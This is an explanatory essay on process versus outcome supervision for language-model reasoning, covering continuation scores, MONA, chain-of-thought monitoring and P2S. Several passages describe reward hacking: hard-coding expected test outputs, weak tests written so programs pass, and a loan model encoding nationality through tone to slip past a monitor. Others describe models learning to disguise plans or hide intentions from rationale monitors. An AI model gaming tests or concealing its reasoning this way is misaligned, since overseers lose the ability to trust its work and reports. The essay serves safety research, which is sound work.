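One of Ought's examples is an AI that advises a business. Training it on outcomes favours decisions that turned out to make money, while training it on process favours decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who examines them with AI tools. A mixed system would use predicted profit only to choose among decisions that look about equally good to the supervisor.

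OpenAI made a similar case in 2023 when it announced the results of Lightman and colleagues. It argued that feedback on steps trains a model to write reasoning that is "endorsed by humans", while feedback on answers may reward an unaligned process. Safer methods sometimes make a system perform worse, a loss called an *alignment tax*. OpenAI claimed that the tax was negative in mathematics, because step labels also led to more correct answers, and said it was unknown how far this would generalize. Lightman and colleagues never trained a generator on the step scores, so their experiments support only the claim about accuracy.

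### Helpful steps that nobody would approve

Both proposals rely on someone judging the steps, but continuation scores involve no such judgment. A soft label depends only on final answers, so two steps that lead the completer to the right answer equally often get the same score, regardless of their content.

In an invented programming task, a solution counts as correct if it passes three tests that the generator can see. From the task alone, the completer passes in 4 of 8 attempts. After a sensible first step it passes in 6, and after the step "return the three outputs that the tests expect" it passes in all 8. The sensible step therefore scores 0.25 for progress and the cheat scores 0.5. A programmer who read both would rank the sensible step higher, using knowledge that the test results don't contain.

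This is harder to do in mathematics because an exact answer is harder to fake than a test result. The usual fault there is a bad argument that reaches the right answer, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

Ought describes a similar problem in MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human data. MuZero has separate networks for representing positions, predicting what follows and evaluating it. Training adjusts them all together to win games, so they need not represent anything a person would recognize, even though they look like parts with meanings of their own. Similarly, a process reward model trained on continuations scores every step separately, although nobody has judged the steps.

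### Approval that doesn't depend on results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned process supervision into a training method whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. A step here is a whole action, such as writing a set of tests, rather than a line of a rationale. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA uses only

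reward for an action = immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens next. The generator can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each action would help.

The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up a later one to earn undeserved reward. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model approved or rejected invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time.

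With ordinary reinforcement learning, the generator learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the ratio of debt to income as very low for a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but when an otherwise identical applicant was English, it stressed how little income was left over. Changing the nationality labels made its decisions much worse, which confirmed that they depended on nationality. The generator trained with MONA did about as well as possible without that information, and changing the labels had little effect.

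In another experiment, a model given ordinary training learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then programs that passed them without solving the full problem. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, more thorough tests.

Farquhar and colleagues exclude continuation scores as a source of approval, citing *Math-Shepherd* as an example. They also tested what amounts to a continuation score from a separate completer. In the loan task, a frozen model made the decision from the rewritten application, and the result served as the approval. The generator again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model acted on it.

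The experiment shows that continuation scores pass on the faults of the final check, even when the completer is frozen. It doesn't show that they corrupt mathematical reasoning, because the loan task, unlike mathematics, had reference decisions that rewarded the use of forbidden information.

A theorem in the paper helps explain this. Suppose that approval is the reward expected if a fixed model π takes over after the action, which is what a continuation score estimates when π is the completer. If the generator always chooses the best action by this measure, then from any situation s

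V_generator(s) ≥ V_π(s)

where V is the expected total reward. Under perfect optimization, the generator ends up at least as good as the completer. But V counts measured reward, so a hack that the completer would finish counts as an improvement too.

*MONA* ranks six sources of approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and whether the action would help. Having the overseer actually finish the task and use the result is less safe, and having the generator finish it in a simulation is less safe still. Playing out the real task and calculating the usual rewards is the least safe, because it recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

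When the completer is a weak, fixed model that stands in for the overseer, the scoring resembles having the overseer finish the task. Steps toward a hack get no reward if the completer would almost never finish the hack, but they are still rewarded if it would finish the hack without detecting that it is a hack. VinePPO uses the current version of the model being trained to write the continuations, so it is close to ordinary reinforcement learning.

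Changing the source of the scores isn't enough. Farquhar and colleagues point out that step rewards don't necessarily prevent hacking if later rewards still flow back to earlier steps. The generator then learns a process that looks good and also brings a high final reward. Methods that use human step labels can therefore fall short of MONA's conditions too:

| Training method | Do step scores depend on final answers? | Do later results affect a step's credit? |
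|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | No step scores | Yes |
| PPO with *Math-Shepherd* scores | Yes | Yes |
| PURE with human step labels | No | Yes |
| Progress under a separate completer, plus answer reward | Yes | Yes, through the answer reward |
| MONA | No | No |

A generator trained with MONA is unlikely to learn a good plan whose merits the overseer can't see, such as AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. MONA also doesn't stop a hack that fits within one action, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test outputs. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems.

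### What the scores still contribute

A defender of continuation scores can accept all this and still claim two benefits. First, the scores assign credit to individual steps of the reasoning, which an answer check can't do. Second, a weak completer rewards only reasoning that it can use, so training with one may keep the generator's reasoning simple enough for a weak overseer to follow.

There is good evidence in mathematics that the scores identify which steps contribute to success. *Math-Shepherd*'s labels mostly matched human ones on grade-school problems, and VinePPO's step-level credit made training faster. However, the scores measure only how much each step changes the chance of success, and in the programming example the cheat raises that chance the most.

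There is much less evidence that weak completers keep reasoning in a form that an overseer can follow. Of the experiments that trained a generator with a weaker model, only the prover-verifier games tested human readers, and their weaker model judged solutions instead of continuing them.

The loan experiments suggest that a frozen completer offers some protection against hacks. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training first produced a hack that needed little coordination between the rewriting and the decision, and later a better one that needed both to change together. A frozen completer can't adapt to the generator, which rules out the better hack. But it still acted on hints of nationality in a text that was supposed to omit it. A completer can use information in a prefix that an overseer would miss when reading it.

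### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Rewarding a model based on its rationale may also make the rationale less useful for catching misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes using an automated monitor to read a model's rationale and flag suspicious behaviour. Rationales can reveal what training discourages a model from showing in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by a more advanced model on coding tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's rationale than when it saw only actions and outputs.

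Training only on answers shapes the reasoning indirectly, through the answers it leads to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the frontier scale of the time did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. Training on the reasoning directly is riskier, since Baker and colleagues found that penalizing a model for revealing bad intentions can teach it to hide them while still misbehaving.

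Developers therefore have reason to keep rationales away from whatever assigns the reward. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders don't see rationales during reinforcement learning. This separation can fail by accident. A technical error at Anthropic, disclosed in a report on Claude Mythos, exposed about 8% of rationales to the reward function. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for the error.

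A completer-based reward can't exclude the rationale, because the completer takes it as input. But the reward doesn't penalize a bad intention in itself. Stating one affects the score only if it changes how often the continuations reach the correct answer.

In the programming example, suppose the generator openly proposes to fake the test results. A completer trained to behave well may ignore the proposal and solve the task honestly, passing in 4 of 8 attempts. If the generator calls the same plan "handling the known cases first", the completer may follow it and pass in all 8. Disguising the plan raises the score from 0.5 to 1. If the completer follows any plan, both versions score 1 and the reward doesn't favor the disguised wording. The danger that Baker and colleagues found could therefore arise here too, but only with some completers.

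Hidden reasoning can also arise when training doesn't penalize stating it. In one loan experiment with ordinary reinforcement learning, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, which meant the generator was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality through tone. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

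The 2026 studies of transfer rewards and tandem training didn't test whether a monitor could still detect bad intentions. Training that keeps rationales in ordinary language might help a monitor, unless the completer's reactions also teach the generator to disguise its plans.

### Tasks without a reference answer

Ought wanted process supervision for long-range forecasting and policy, which have no reference answers for continuation scores to use. Substitutes mostly address an easier case, in which a reference answer exists but a right answer can be worded in many ways. One approach, RLPR (Reinforcement Learning with Reference Probability Reward), uses the generator's own probabilities. The generator π writes a rationale z for a question q and gets

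reward = log π(reference answer given q, z)

The reward is higher if the rationale makes the reference answer more probable, however the generator words its own answer.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, extended this idea to individual steps. In their method, Probabilistic Process Supervision, the generator first sees the question with its reference answer and writes several rationales. The method keeps the one that makes the reference answer most probable. It then scores each prefix of an ordinary solution by how much it raises the probability of the remaining part of that chosen rationale:

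step reward = maxₜ [ log π(sₜ given q, prefix) − log π(sₜ given q, masked prefix) ]

where sₜ is the chosen rationale from step t onwards. The maximum allows the prefix to connect with the chosen rationale at any point. The final step instead gets the log-probability of the reference answer. Later steps have more weight, and the combined score serves as the reward only when none of the sampled solutions to a problem is right.

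In one example, two solutions both reach wrong answers. A step that identifies the right entities in the first solution gets 0.87, while a step that uses the wrong dates in the second gets 0.12. Answer-only training would treat the two solutions alike.

The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on DROP, a reading comprehension test that involves arithmetic and sorting, and on open-ended medical exam questions. The table averages the verdicts of three models that judged the answers.

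| Training | DROP | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 21.8% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO rewarding word overlap with the reference answer | 68.4% | 22.4% |
| RLPR | 67.6% | 22.9% |
| P2S | 70.7% | 24.3% |

P2S beat RLPR by 3.1 points on DROP and 1.3 on the medical questions. With 2,000 test questions per dataset, each result has a standard error of about one point, so the medical gain could be due to chance. Choosing the reference rationale at random lowered accuracy on DROP to 66.2%, below the 68.4% from training without step rewards.

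Unlike continuation scores, P2S rewards a particular line of reasoning, but no person has approved that line. The generator wrote it after seeing the answer, and the method selected it by the probability of the answer. P2S therefore still needs a reference answer, although it doesn't need exact matching.

### Process and outcome models beyond mathematics

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared process and outcome reward models on ten-option MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. The team trained two models of each kind, one to give scores directly and one to write out its checks first.

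In mathematics, with human labels from PRM800K, the direct process model generally beat the direct outcome model, but across the 14 subjects the two did about equally well at best-of-N. The outcome model that wrote out its checks did best overall, while the process model that wrote out its checks was not competitive.

One explanation is noise in the step labels, which came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model acting as a judge. When the researchers added errors to PRM800K's labels, the direct process model got much worse. They also blame longer solutions, which give a process model more chances to reject a sound step.

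The evidence on length is mixed. Across subjects, the gain over majority voting correlated with average solution length at −0.61 for the process model that wrote out its checks, but at only −0.06 for the direct process model. The model that wrote out its checks was also at a disadvantage because the researchers discarded training examples whose verdicts didn't match the labels. This left it with 94,156 examples, compared with 171,780 for the outcome model, and removed a disproportionate share of long solutions.

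The study also counts some successes of process supervision as failures. In 15.3% of its ProcessBench cases, at least one step is wrong but the final answer is right. Process models did particularly badly on these because the test's only criterion was whether the final answer was right. Lee and colleagues describe these solutions as recoveries from earlier mistakes, but a solution can also reach the right answer because of a mistake, and a model meant to supervise the reasoning should reject such a solution.

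Outcome models can also learn to use the reasoning steps, even though they are trained only on final answers. When the researchers replaced all but the last step with steps from other solutions, the outcome models' performance dropped significantly. Uesato and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion.

A judge supplied the step labels, so the study doesn't test continuation scores directly. Continuation scores would also work poorly on multiple-choice questions, because a completer can guess the right answer. Lee and colleagues caution that their results may not generalize to open-ended writing, since every task had an answer to check.
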